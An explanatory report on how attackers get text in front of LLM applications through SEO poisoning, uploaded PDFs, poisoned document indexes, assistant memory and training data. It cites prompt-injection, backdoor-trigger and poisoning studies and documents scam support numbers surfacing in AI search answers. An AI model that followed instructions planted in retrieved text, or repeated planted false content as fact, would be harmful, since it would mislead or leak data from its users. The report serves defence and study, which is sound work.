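# SEO poisoning and malicious document uploads as routes into LLM applications

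## How outside content enters an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. On its own, it has no access to this morning's train times or a company's expenses policy. An LLM application is a product that gives the model outside material to read along with the question. A chatbot with web search gives it web pages, and a company assistant gives it files, support tickets and emails. Strangers wrote much of this material, and some of them wrote it to mislead.

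SEO poisoning and malicious document uploads are two ways to get an attacker's text in front of the model. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of making a page rank well in search results. SEO poisoning manipulates search rankings so that harmful or false pages appear among the top results. A malicious upload puts a file where the application will find it. Neither requires a password to the application or access to the model, because the attacker works only through text that the model reads. A poisoned document here means one that someone wrote or altered so that an LLM application reading it will mislead or act against its user.

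### Search poisoning and two kinds of upload

SEO poisoning is older than chatbots. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how criminals in the late 2000s filled the search engine results pages (SERPs) for trending searches with pages that pushed fake anti-virus software. In April 2010, Google reported that it had analysed 240 million web pages over 13 months and found more than 11,000 domains distributing the fake programs, about 15% of all the malware domains it detected in that time. Later operations targeted narrower searches. In 2021, the security firm Sophos described one, Gootloader, that had hacked a Canadian medical practice's website and made it rank first on Google for an obscure type of real estate agreement. The planted pages inherited the ranking history of the practice's domain and showed the trap only to visitors who arrived from a Google result. Sophos estimated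 that the gang was using some 400 hacked servers at any one time. By September 2022, MITRE had given the technique its own entry in its widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

In one kind of upload, the attacker puts a file on somebody else's website, using a free hosting account, a form that accepts attachments or software with a known vulnerability. The file then has an address on a respectable organisation's site, and search engines index it like anything else there. In *From Attachments to SEO*, Stivala, Graziano and colleagues (2023) studied 176,208 PDFs that two security companies had collected between December 2020 and June 2021. Nearly all of these "clickbait PDFs" contained no malware. The first page showed bait, such as a fake "I am not a robot" box, and clicking it led to a scam site. The team found that three groups of these PDFs, 89% of the whole set, reached their victims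 through search engines, although earlier researchers had treated such PDFs as email attachments.

In a follow-up study, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues (2024) explain how such files rise in search rankings. Each PDF contains 13 to 30 links to other clickbait PDFs, which raises their standing in any ranking that counts links, and the host's good reputation raises it further. Over 17 months, the researchers gathered 4.6 million links to suspected files on 177,835 hosts, and about 2.7 million of the links returned a clickbait PDF at least once. They then warned 1,545 affected parties. Some cleaned up, but 97% of the notified websites later served clickbait PDFs that the researchers had not seen before, presumably because most owners deleted the files without fixing the flaw that let them be uploaded. Both studies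 concern traps for people, not for chatbots, but AI search, which searches the web and writes an answer from the pages, can also find the files that a search engine shows to people.

The other kind of upload goes to the application itself. The attacker attaches a PDF to a support chat, sends a CV through a recruitment form, saves a document in a shared folder that the company's AI assistant indexes, or emails someone whose AI assistant reads the inbox. The attacker needs a channel that accepts files from outsiders, but doesn't have to outrank other web pages. Once uploaded, the file may be stored alongside the company's own documents with nothing to distinguish it from them. Sometimes the victim combines the two routes by downloading a poisoned file from a website and giving it to a chatbot to summarise.

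### One document's way through the pipeline

Most applications that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the name and described one advantage of the method, which is that an operator can update the system by replacing the stored documents, without retraining the model. Anyone else who manages to add a document can also influence the system's answers this way.

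A PDF purportedly from a supplier first has to enter the ingestion pipeline, which fetches or accepts documents, extracts their text, splits it and writes it to the data store that the application later reads from. According to Microsoft's guide to designing such systems, documents are either pushed into the pipeline, as when someone uploads a file, or pulled in, as when software crawls a website or a shared drive.

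The next step is text extraction, in which software removes the layout and keeps the words. It also keeps hidden text, meaning words that a human reader would not notice, such as white type on a white background. After extraction, hidden text looks the same as the rest.

The pipeline then cuts the text into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's current service, is 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. A new chunk therefore starts every 400 tokens, and most sentences in a long file appear in two chunks. Each chunk is retrieved without the rest of its document, so the letterhead, the date or a disclaimer on the first page may well be missing. Many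 pipelines try to make up for this by attaching a title, a summary and keywords to each chunk, but in Microsoft's description the pipeline generates these from the chunk's own content, so an attacker who writes a poisoned document largely controls them too.

A second, smaller model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text and can be used to find chunks close in meaning to a question. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their magnitudes. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. OpenAI gives the example of someone asking when we went to the moon. A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65% despite sharing no words with the question, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares the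 most words but scores 28%. An attacker targeting this kind of search gains more from writing a passage that is clearly about the question than from stuffing a page with keywords.

The pipeline stores chunk and embedding together in an index, and there the document waits. When a user asks something, the application computes an embedding for the question too, compares it with those in the index and takes the k closest chunks. This is top-k retrieval. In the system of Lewis and colleagues the probability of picking passage z for question x follows the rule

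p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d(z) and q(x) are the embeddings of passage and question. The rule has no term for who wrote the passage, when, or whether it is true. Finally the application packs the k chunks and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer from that.

An invented example shows what a planted chunk does. An employee asks the company assistant which bank account to use to pay Harlow Printing, a supplier. The index holds three accurate chunks about this, and the application retrieves two chunks (k = 2). Someone then plants a false notice about "new bank details" in the index.

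| Chunk | Similarity to the question | Retrieved before | Retrieved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted notice of new bank details | 0.71 | not yet in the index | yes |
| Supplier record with the real account | 0.62 | yes | yes |
| Finance rule: telephone the supplier before accepting a new account | 0.58 | yes | no |
| Last year's invoice | 0.55 | no | no |

The finance rule is still in the index, but it ranks one place too low to reach the model. The model instead receives an old record and a newer-looking notice that contradicts it. A second planted chunk scoring above 0.62 would push out the real account as well, and a single long document might supply both planted chunks because chunks overlap.

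The attacker's chunk must therefore rank among the top k results, and its wording must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Both are feasible under laboratory conditions. *RAG security* (Schneider, 2026) cites the PoisonedRAG experiment, in which planting five texts per question in a store of millions succeeded more than 90% of the time.

According to OpenAI's documentation, its file search tool also rewrites the user's question, runs a keyword search alongside the semantic search, and reranks the results before the model receives them. The tool's default minimum score is zero, so a weak match can still reach the model if nothing better turns up. This helps an attacker most in a data void, a question that few reliable pages address, because a planted page has little competition there. In AI search, by contrast, a web search engine makes the first selection. It weighs links and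 domain reputation as well as text, so SEO poisoning techniques carry over to AI search.

### False content and planted instructions

The notice about Harlow's bank account is false content, meaning an untrue statement that the model repeats as fact. In a sense the application has worked as its developers intended, by answering from documents.

A poisoned document can also contain instructions. Suppose the same PDF included a line in white type telling the assistant not to mention the finance rule, or to send the supplier list to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions placed in material it reads as if its user or developer had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the idea early and named it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, writers on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the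 person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, since the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page all reach the model as text. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

The 2023 paper "Not What You've Signed Up For" demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content that an LLM application later reads. The targets were Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, code-completion tools, and some applications built for the study. In the Bing Chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on a web page took effect even when the user could not see them. The delivery routes listed in the paper include web pages promoted by SEO, poisoned files in a document collection, and emails to an assistant. The demonstrations used systems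 from early 2023, and the paper gives no success rates for today's systems, but its explanation of why the attack is possible does not depend on one model.

An injected instruction and a planted false statement can have similar consequences, since the instruction may tell the model to misreport a document, which also gives the user a false statement. The poisoned text differs, however, and this matters for detection. A filter can look for commands because a supplier's notice has little reason to address an AI system, but this doesn't help it catch a false account number, which has the same form as a true one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 135 works on RAG security, describes a more general form of this difficulty, in which many defences at the later stages rely on poisoned text standing out as an anomaly, while newer attacks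 use fluent text that fits its surroundings.

The harm a malicious instruction can do depends on what the application is allowed to do. An application that only answers questions can mislead its user, but one that can also send email can leak the contents of the user's inbox.

### How long the poison lasts

Poisoning is easiest to recover from when an application reads live web results. AI search that looks up pages afresh for each question stops retrieving a poisoned page once it disappears or drops in the ranking, though that may take a while. Stivala and colleagues note that earlier research found phishing pages stayed online for a day or two, whereas distributors of clickbait PDFs depend on large numbers of files staying up for long periods. Given their 97% figure, the same host may also already hold another clickbait PDF.

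A stored document index keeps its own copy of each document. If the pipeline fetched a page in March and the page's owner corrected it in April, the index serves the March text until someone fetches the page again or deletes the entry. Until then, one poisoned chunk can appear in the answers given to every user whose question is similar enough to it. Deletion is quick, though OpenAI warns that search results may include content from a removed file for a short period.

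Injected instructions can also persist in an assistant's saved memory, the notes that some assistants write about a user and read back in later conversations. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection could persist by having the assistant copy it into memory. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT, in an attack he called SpAIware. According to Schneider, the user only had to visit a malicious website or have ChatGPT analyse a malicious document. This put instructions into ChatGPT's memory that made it send the user's conversations to the attacker's server across sessions. Deleting the original document does not remove the instructions, because they are now in a note that the assistant wrote. They remain until someone reads through the memory and recognises the entry as malicious.

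Training data is the worst case because the text affects the model's own parameters, and corrections to the source may arrive too late. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways to attack the collections developers train on. Many developers use Wikipedia's official snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can work out to the minute when an article will be copied and edit it just before. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the snapshot keeps the altered text. Other collections are lists of web addresses, some of them on expired domains, and anyone who buys such a domain controls what developers download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections.

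Attackers can also plant text in comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would survive into a training set. To avoid spamming real sites, they used saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of the training collection they used for comparison. The 3.4% figure overstates attackers' access because it counts every page with comments as one where a stranger can post.

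In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted the same number of poisoned documents in each model's training data. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, even though the poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text; with 100, the attack failed. The figure of 250 does not carry over to false content, because producing gibberish on a trigger is quite different from repeating a false claim about a product or a war. Graf and colleagues tested something closer to false content by planting a preference for one company over its rival. The models showed the preference, but it faded during the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A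 model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one of 709 million kept under 15%. Souly and colleagues also saw a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, weaken slowly under continued training on clean text. Later training can therefore dilute this kind of poison, but it cannot be deleted like a database entry, and Graf and colleagues note that removing it may require retraining the model from scratch.

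### Why people call it a supply-chain problem, and where that misleads

Security bodies often describe poisoned documents as a supply-chain problem. The term comes from software, where a program usually consists largely of packages other people wrote, so a vulnerability in one package can affect every program that uses it. An LLM application depends on the documents it reads in the same way. If a university runs an outdated upload form, a stranger can put a PDF on the university's domain, a search engine may rank it highly because of the domain, and a chatbot may quote it to a customer of an unrelated firm. The chatbot's developer never chose the university as a supplier and does not know what software it runs. Stivala and colleagues found outdated software on 12,927 of the sites in their 2024 study.

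Schneider, a consultant who sells assessments of this kind and so has an interest in the matter, says companies check what users type but accept documents unchecked as internal data, though both end up in the same prompt. Research has a similar gap. Of the 64 attack papers Xu and colleagues counted, 42 were mainly about poisoning the store before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers were mainly about protecting it at that stage.

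Software has safeguards that text lacks. A publisher can sign a package to show who released it, and number its versions so that users can be told which version is bad and which one fixes it. These measures don't prove that a package is harmless, but they let everyone examine the same package and know which version to replace. A version number can't make a statement about a bank account true, and a statement that was correct until recently may now be wrong.

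For the lists with expired domains, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. Anyone downloading the collection could then check that they had what its maintainers had first seen. Six of the ten collections they studied adopted the check. However, it also rejects images that someone has harmlessly resized, and it proves only that the content is unchanged, so it can't detect content that was false from the start. Because of this limit, the team recommended different defenses against well-timed edits to Wikipedia, either taking the snapshots in random order or holding new edits back for a while and applying trusted moderators' corrections before adding anything to the snapshot.

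## Fake support numbers in PDFs uploaded to university and government sites

Scammers combine malicious uploads with SEO poisoning to spread fake customer-service numbers. A scammer puts a PDF containing a fake number on the website of a university or public agency, a search engine ranks the file highly, and an AI search system gives the number to someone who wanted to call an airline. *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, an alert that the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox published on 24 July 2025, describes this sequence.

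ZeroFox's analysts searched Bing for a way to contact a travel company. One of the first results was a PDF with false contact details on the University of Michigan's shared drive. The drive held dozens of similar PDFs about companies in several industries, all less than a day old. The analysts found more fake contact details on sites belonging to the University of Texas, Texas A&M, the University of Maryland and the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board, among others. They then found that an AI-written answer on Google included a number they had seen in a PDF on a University of Texas site.

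Spam PDFs appeared on university and government sites years before AI search began to pick up such files. In June 2023, TechRadar's *Criminals publish ads for hacking services on US government websites* described PDFs that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had found on the sites of several US states and of universities including Stanford and Yale. Some of the phone numbers are older. In *Dial F for Fraud*, which covers fake support lines for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, Graphika traced one number through near-identical scams back to November 2016.

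### From the upload to the phone call

The upload puts the scammer's PDF on a trusted domain. Only US educational institutions and government bodies can register .edu and .gov domains, and a PDF about airline refunds benefits from the domain's reputation even when the site has nothing to do with airlines, such as a gambling regulator's.

Accounts differ on how the files get onto the sites. ZeroFox describes uploads and advises site owners about their upload features. Graphika found the PDFs it studied on 14 "likely compromised" websites, many of which ran WordPress. In the 2023 case, SC Media reported that Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton pointed to misconfigured services and other weaknesses in the sites. All of these probably happen, and an outsider who finds a PDF usually can't tell how it got there.

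ZeroFox found that the scammers write their pages as questions, typically about how to contact a particular company. The planted passage is therefore similar to what a customer will ask, whether the search system compares keywords or embeddings, and a model can easily repeat a short answer with a phone number in it. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025) describes the same style in a campaign that Woodard investigated for the security firm Cyjax. She found 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, all with the same phone number, which one page listed nine times. The pages had no visual design, probably to make the text easy for search engines' crawlers to collect.

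The scammers then spread the material to other sites. ZeroFox found it reposted on Goodreads, a book review site, and in long lists of links on Pastebin, where anyone can publish text. The links help search engines find the PDFs, and the copies make the fake number look corroborated. For example, an AI search system might give its model five passages about how to reach an airline, three of which contain the same number because the same person wrote them.

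Finally, the AI search system writes an answer that includes the number but leaves out most of the text around it. The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) gives an example from AI Mode, Google's conversational search. When asked about changing a Royal Caribbean cruise, AI Mode showed a scam number alongside the cruise line's real one. The scam number came from a PDF on a US federal health agency's website. The PDF was so full of keywords that anyone who opened it would have recognised it as spam, but customers don't need to open it because the answer already gives them the number.

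Woodard points out that the phone call also gets around what people have learned about fraud. Many know to distrust a stranger who calls claiming to be from their bank, but here the victim makes the call, often after looking up the number to be safe.

Companies make these scams easier when they are hard to reach. Marcia Hannon, a traveller whose case The Points Guy investigated, was trying to change a Swiss International Air Lines flight for a group of six people in their 70s and 80s. The phone number on their tickets was dead, and there were 47 people ahead of her in the online chat. After more than an hour she hadn't moved up the queue, so she searched Google. If an airline's website doesn't plainly state a phone number, a search for one comes close to being a data void.

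### Aurascape and Dark Sourcery

In December 2025, the AI security company Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real-world campaign to systematically manipulate web content so that AI search would recommend scam airline numbers. Its researchers had asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number and received a scammer's. When they asked about booking with British Airways, the assistant gave the same number and described it as commonly used. The two airlines are competitors with no reason to share a reservations line, which suggests the number was planted. The technology news site Gizmodo identified the assistant as Perplexity, an AI search service. Aurascape also saw Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, give several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, with instructions for booking.

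Aurascape traced the material to government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. It calls the method generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping web content so that AI search cites or repeats it. Honest marketers also use GEO. The planted pages contained false content but no instructions to the model, and Aurascape says this was not prompt injection.

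In some of Aurascape's tests, the assistant gave the airline's correct number but had drawn on pages that contained scam numbers. Lead researcher Qi Deng concluded that it was only a matter of time before more of these sources affected the answers. That may be right, but the result could also mean that the system was good at telling real numbers from fake ones. Either way, the search step was letting the planted pages through.

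Earlier reports weaken the claim to be first. ZeroFox had described a very similar campaign five months earlier, and Woodard's report came out in October. In August 2025 The Washington Post reported that a customer, Alex Rivlin, had called a fake Royal Caribbean number. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that Google's AI Overviews allegedly gave him the number. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* adds that the Post's reporters found the same number in Google and ChatGPT, presented as the support line for Disney and Princess cruises.

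The largest count comes from Vigilance Security, an Israeli company that published research in September 2026 on a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the company's detection system had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts were appearing every day on government and university sites and on social media. Some disguised the phone number's digits so that they got past filters but a model could still read them. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the researchers found tens of thousands of pages, some leading to fake login pages or software updates instead of a phone line.

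The researchers also called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with flight bookings or bank accounts, and the conversation could then turn to card details. Globes describes professional-sounding call centres that offered to do what the caller wanted for far more than the official price. A customer who is overcharged for a flight change may never learn that the agent didn't work for the airline.

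The figure of 374 counts the brands that the attackers targeted, not the brands for which a chatbot gave out a false number. ilSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, notes that the figure comes from Vigilance's own research, not an independent census, and that nobody has determined the campaign's full extent.

ZeroFox, Aurascape, Graphika and Vigilance all sell security or monitoring services, so they benefit if the problem looks large. The Points Guy's investigation, published on 27 October 2026, is useful because the consumer advocate who wrote it, Michelle Couch-Friedman, came to the subject through travellers' complaints. She put dozens of questions about refunds and flight changes to Google, and the top results repeatedly included Rutgers University's website, where scammers had placed hundreds of PDFs. When she searched about Swiss flight problems, AI Mode recommended a supposed escalation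 line and cited a fertility clinic's hacked website. Her searches were informal, but they support the main points of the vendors' reports.

### Whether a .edu address persuades the model

ZeroFox states that models such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot score sources by domain and generally rate .gov and .edu sites as more trustworthy. The company cites no documentation from Google or Microsoft and reports no test of this claim.

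Google's search ranking is a simpler explanation for what ZeroFox saw. The ranking already favours reputable domains, and if it puts a Rutgers PDF near the top, the PDF reaches the model even if the model itself gives university domains no extra weight. Couch-Friedman also attributes the success of the Rutgers files to the .edu domain, and she too is inferring this from the results she saw.

Some evidence suggests that scammers don't need a trusted domain. All of Woodard's 154 pages were on a free Cloudflare hosting service that anyone can use. A Reddit user complained that Google's AI had given the campaign's number as the contact for United Airlines, though this is a single report and the number may have come from another page. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) also supports this view, since it says the numbers probably come from various low-profile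 sites and forums.

Testing whether AI search systems favor .edu sites would require publishing the same harmless text on a .edu site and an ordinary one, giving both pages similar links, and querying the system many times to see which page it cites. The result would reflect both the search engine's ranking and the model's choice of sources. A separate test could isolate the model's choice by giving it both passages directly, with only the web addresses different. None of these reports includes either experiment.

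An LLM application that accepts anything from .edu or .gov domains would have accepted the PDFs at Michigan and Rutgers. It makes more sense to check whether the source is an authority on the question, and a university is not an authority on Emirates' phone number.

### Why the answers are hard to reproduce

After Aurascape's announcement, Gizmodo ran quick tests and couldn't get a fake number. Perplexity declined to give any number for Emirates. It replied that several conflicting numbers were circulating online, that those in search results or PDFs were often spam, and that the user should go to the airline's website.

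This is weak evidence against Aurascape's findings. Perplexity's answer described the material Aurascape had reported, so it could probably still retrieve the planted pages. Either the system handled them better this time or, as Gizmodo suspected, the company had changed something after the report. Refusing to give a number protects the user from this scam but is less useful than giving a correct one.

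Answers from AI search vary partly because the model usually picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different text. The search results it uses also change as pages appear, disappear and move in the ranking, and they may differ by country or by the exact wording of the question. The company may also update the model or add a filter without announcing it. A researcher in Tel Aviv can therefore see a fake support number on Monday that an engineer in California doesn't see on Thursday, even if neither has made a mistake.

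Even if nothing changes between tests, a handful of clean answers says little about a fault that appears only now and then. If the system gives the false number in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is

(1 − p)^n

| Share of answers with the false number | No false number in 10 tries | In 30 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
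| 10% | 34.9% | 4.2% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 74.0% | 36.6% |

If 5% of answers give the scammer's number, someone who asks ten times will more likely than not never see it, but about 500 of every 10,000 customers who ask will. Real tests are less informative than the table suggests, because ten tries from one office in one afternoon will mostly draw on the same search results and so aren't independent.

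The vendors have not shown how often the fake numbers appear in answers. A screenshot proves only that an answer occurred once. ZeroFox says it repeated its finding with other phone numbers, websites and brands, but doesn't say how many attempts it made or what share succeeded. Aurascape's announcement gives no rate either. A stronger report would list the exact questions, how often the researchers asked each one, when and where they asked it, and the pages each answer cited.

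To attribute a wrong support number to an attack, researchers have to show that it came from a scammer. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a marketing agency's test of seven models on 178 questions about brands. With errors that common, a wrong number alone is poor evidence, since the model may have found an outdated listing or made the number up. The evidence is much stronger when researchers find the same number in a planted PDF, as ZeroFox did.

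### What Google and OpenAI replied

Vigilance's researchers reported Dark Sourcery to OpenAI and Google. According to Globes, OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a language model's responses vary from one query to the next. Google answered that misleading AI-generated information was out of scope for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) gives the same account, citing the magazine Israel Defense. Neither article quotes Google or OpenAI directly, so the companies' replies reach readers through Vigilance's researchers.

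Google's position has some merit. Bug bounties exist for flaws that an engineer can confirm and fix in the code, such as a missing permission check. No one had broken into Google, and search spam teams usually handle the removal of pages with false phone numbers. If the bounty program paid for every wrong answer, it would receive too many reports to handle.

OpenAI's reason is harder to accept, because if variation between answers is enough to close a report, no report of an intermittent fault can succeed, however many customers it affects. OpenAI could instead ask for the fault's rate over a fixed number of tries. It had also responded differently a year earlier. In the Washington Post article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had referenced with the bogus cruise number appeared to be gone, and that its information could take time to update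 after abusive content was removed. It treated the problem as one of stale sources and did not dispute that ChatGPT had used them.

The researchers replied that they had supplied documented evidence of active scams. Dan Lasker, one of the three, told Globes that consumers would remain completely unprotected as long as the technology companies refused to recognise AI-generated disinformation as a security vulnerability. "Completely" is an overstatement, because Google removes some of this material, but his complaint about responsibility is stronger. The researchers had also approached some of the impersonated companies, and most answered that the matter was not theirs to deal with because their own systems were intact.

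Google treats the numbers as spam in its public statements. In August 2025 it told The Washington Post that it had taken action on several of the examples and was working on broader improvements for "rarer queries like these". It also said, as TechSpot reported, that AI Overviews generally did well at directing people to official information. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* (2026) quotes Google telling Couch-Friedman, more than a year later, that it was still making updates to strengthen its spam-fighting systems. By then AI Mode was giving out scam numbers even for queries that were not rare, including searches for "Swiss Air" and Expedia.

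Nobody has published a count of victims. Kurir says the number of people who fell for Dark Sourcery is unknown, and the best-documented cases involve individuals. Hannon signed a card authorisation form that carried the Swiss logo. A digital marketplace unconnected to the airline then tried to charge her $4,500, but American Express flagged the charge as suspicious before it went through. She remembered only that Google had presented the number as valid and had not noted which website it came from, so it may have come from an ordinary search result rather than an AI answer. Couch-Friedman says she regularly hears from travellers who have lost thousands of dollars this way, and that banks sometimes absorb the loss because an investigation would cost more. Such losses are unlikely to appear in public statistics.

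### What the host site can do, and what it can't

ZeroFox advises administrators of .edu and .gov sites to require a login or a bot check on their upload pages, and to watch for sudden increases in uploads. A login ties each file to an account that the administrator can close. A bot check makes mass uploading slower and more expensive, though a person can still pass it and upload a few files. An alert for sudden increases could have detected the uploads at Michigan, where dozens of PDFs about unrelated companies appeared within a day.

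Site operators can also check whether an upload needs a public URL. An attachment to an enquiry form is for the staff who handle the enquiry, so there is rarely a reason to let search engines index it. If visitors need to see uploaded files, staff can approve each one first.

None of this helps if the attacker got in through a vulnerability in the site's software or with a stolen administrator password. In that case, the owner has to find and close that entry point, or new files will appear, as they did on most of the sites that Stivala and colleagues warned.

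Administrators may not notice the files. At Rutgers, Google linked to the PDFs but the university's own pages did not, so someone browsing the site would have seen nothing wrong. The university's press office was sceptical until Couch-Friedman sent the web addresses. A university can check for such files by searching Google for its own domain together with the names of a few airlines and banks.

Deleting the PDF doesn't immediately remove the number from AI answers. When Couch-Friedman followed a reference in Google's AI Mode to a page at the University of California, Merced, she got an error message. Administrators had already taken the page down, but AI Mode was still drawing on it. She reports that such traces can last for days or even weeks unless someone alerts Google. Globes, citing the researchers, reports that AI search also continues to draw on copies in web archives such as archive.org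 after the original is gone.

Individual takedowns seem to do some good, although the researchers conclude that they are futile. A deleted PDF can no longer draw new visitors or lend the university's name to the number. The host controls only its own copy, however. It can ask Google to drop the result, but it can do nothing about the same number on Goodreads, in a Yelp review or on another university's website.

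## Lookalike download and login sites in chatbot answers

Chatbots can give out false web addresses as well as false phone numbers. On 26 May 2026, Microsoft described a campaign that appears to have reached some of its victims this way. The attackers built fake download pages for free Windows utilities such as HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo, which report on a computer's hardware. People who install these tools often own powerful graphics cards, which the attackers wanted to use for cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without permission. Microsoft has linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March 2026.

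The download contained the genuine utility and a malicious file that silently installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely. The attackers used it to install mining software, and could later have used the same access to steal data or deploy ransomware.

The campaign relied on SEO poisoning, but in April Microsoft also saw reports that chatbots were linking to the attackers' sites when people asked where to download the utilities.

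### How good the evidence for the chatbot link is

Microsoft says of the April reports only that users "may have been directed" to the malicious domains. It also shows one chatbot answer with links to domains that Microsoft later tied to the campaign. Its remaining evidence is traffic metadata from VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses against many security products. For some of the domains, this metadata listed chatbots as a possible source of the visit.

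Trend Micro's Japanese report *生成AIチャットボットの回答から危険サイトへ誘導される事例を確認* identifies at least 422 referrals from ChatGPT and Gemini to dangerous sites in the company's data for February 2026, including fake shops, phishing pages and malware downloads. The company used two signals to identify the referrals. ChatGPT sometimes adds a tag with its own name to the links in its answers, and a browser may send a website the address of the page the visitor came from.

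A tag or referrer is fairly good evidence that someone followed a link from a chatbot, but it does not show what they asked, as Trend Micro acknowledges. The person may have asked for a download or pasted in a suspicious address to ask whether it was safe. A researcher testing the chatbot would leave the same trace.

Microsoft says its finding is based on observed patterns and correlated data, and that the example answer does not indicate a systemic issue with any specific AI service. It does not say how many reports it received or estimate how many infections began in a chatbot. It also does not describe any page that the attackers wrote specifically for AI search. A chatbot with web search could have retrieved the pages that already ranked well.

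Later accounts were less cautious. Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* changed "may have been directed" to a statement that Microsoft had identified cases of users being directed to the sites. The OECD's incident entry *AI Chatbot Recommendations Abused to Spread Cryptojacking Malware*, whose text is AI-generated, calls the AI system's role in the harm "pivotal". Microsoft is partly responsible, because its post presents the chatbot route as fact in the opening paragraph and gives the caveats later.

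### Addresses that the model made up

A chatbot can give a wrong login address without an attacker's involvement. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (July 2025), the anti-phishing company Netcraft reported asking models of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were ones an ordinary user might ask, for example after losing a bookmark. Netcraft counted 131 different hostnames on 97 domains in the answers. Of those domains, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand, 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 (29%) were unregistered, inactive or parked (owned by someone but with no real site).

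Captain (2025) pointed out in *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns* that Netcraft identified none of the wrong domains as active phishing sites and did not say whether it used a live chatbot that could check its links. Netcraft has since described the systems it tested as "non-browser AI assistants", so the models were probably writing addresses from patterns in their training data, where a brand's name followed by a plausible ending looks much like a real address. Credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, and Netcraft attributes this to their appearing less often in training data.

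Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the model gave it, so its figures don't support its conclusion that over a third of people who ask a chatbot where to log in could end up on a site outside the brand's control. If a model answers the same question 100 times, giving the correct domain 95 times and five different wrong ones once each, five of the six distinct domains (83%) are wrong, but only 5% of the answers are. Netcraft did not publish the share of answers that contained a wrong address.

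A chatbot asked for a bank's login page may invent an address. While nobody owns the domain, a user who clicks on the address gets an error message. But an attacker can ask the model the same question, register one of the unowned domains it suggests and put a copy of the bank's login page there. The attacker doesn't have to poison any web pages or outrank the real bank in a search engine. Removing poisoned pages from the web would not prevent this attack, since the address never came from a page.

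Netcraft argues that brands can't solve this by registering the invented domains themselves, because a model can always produce new variations. But an attacker has little reason to buy a domain that the model suggests once in 10,000 answers, and the brand can find the more frequent ones by asking the model the same questions. How practical it is to register them depends on how often the model repeats the same domains, which Netcraft's test does not show.

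### Live phishing pages in AI search

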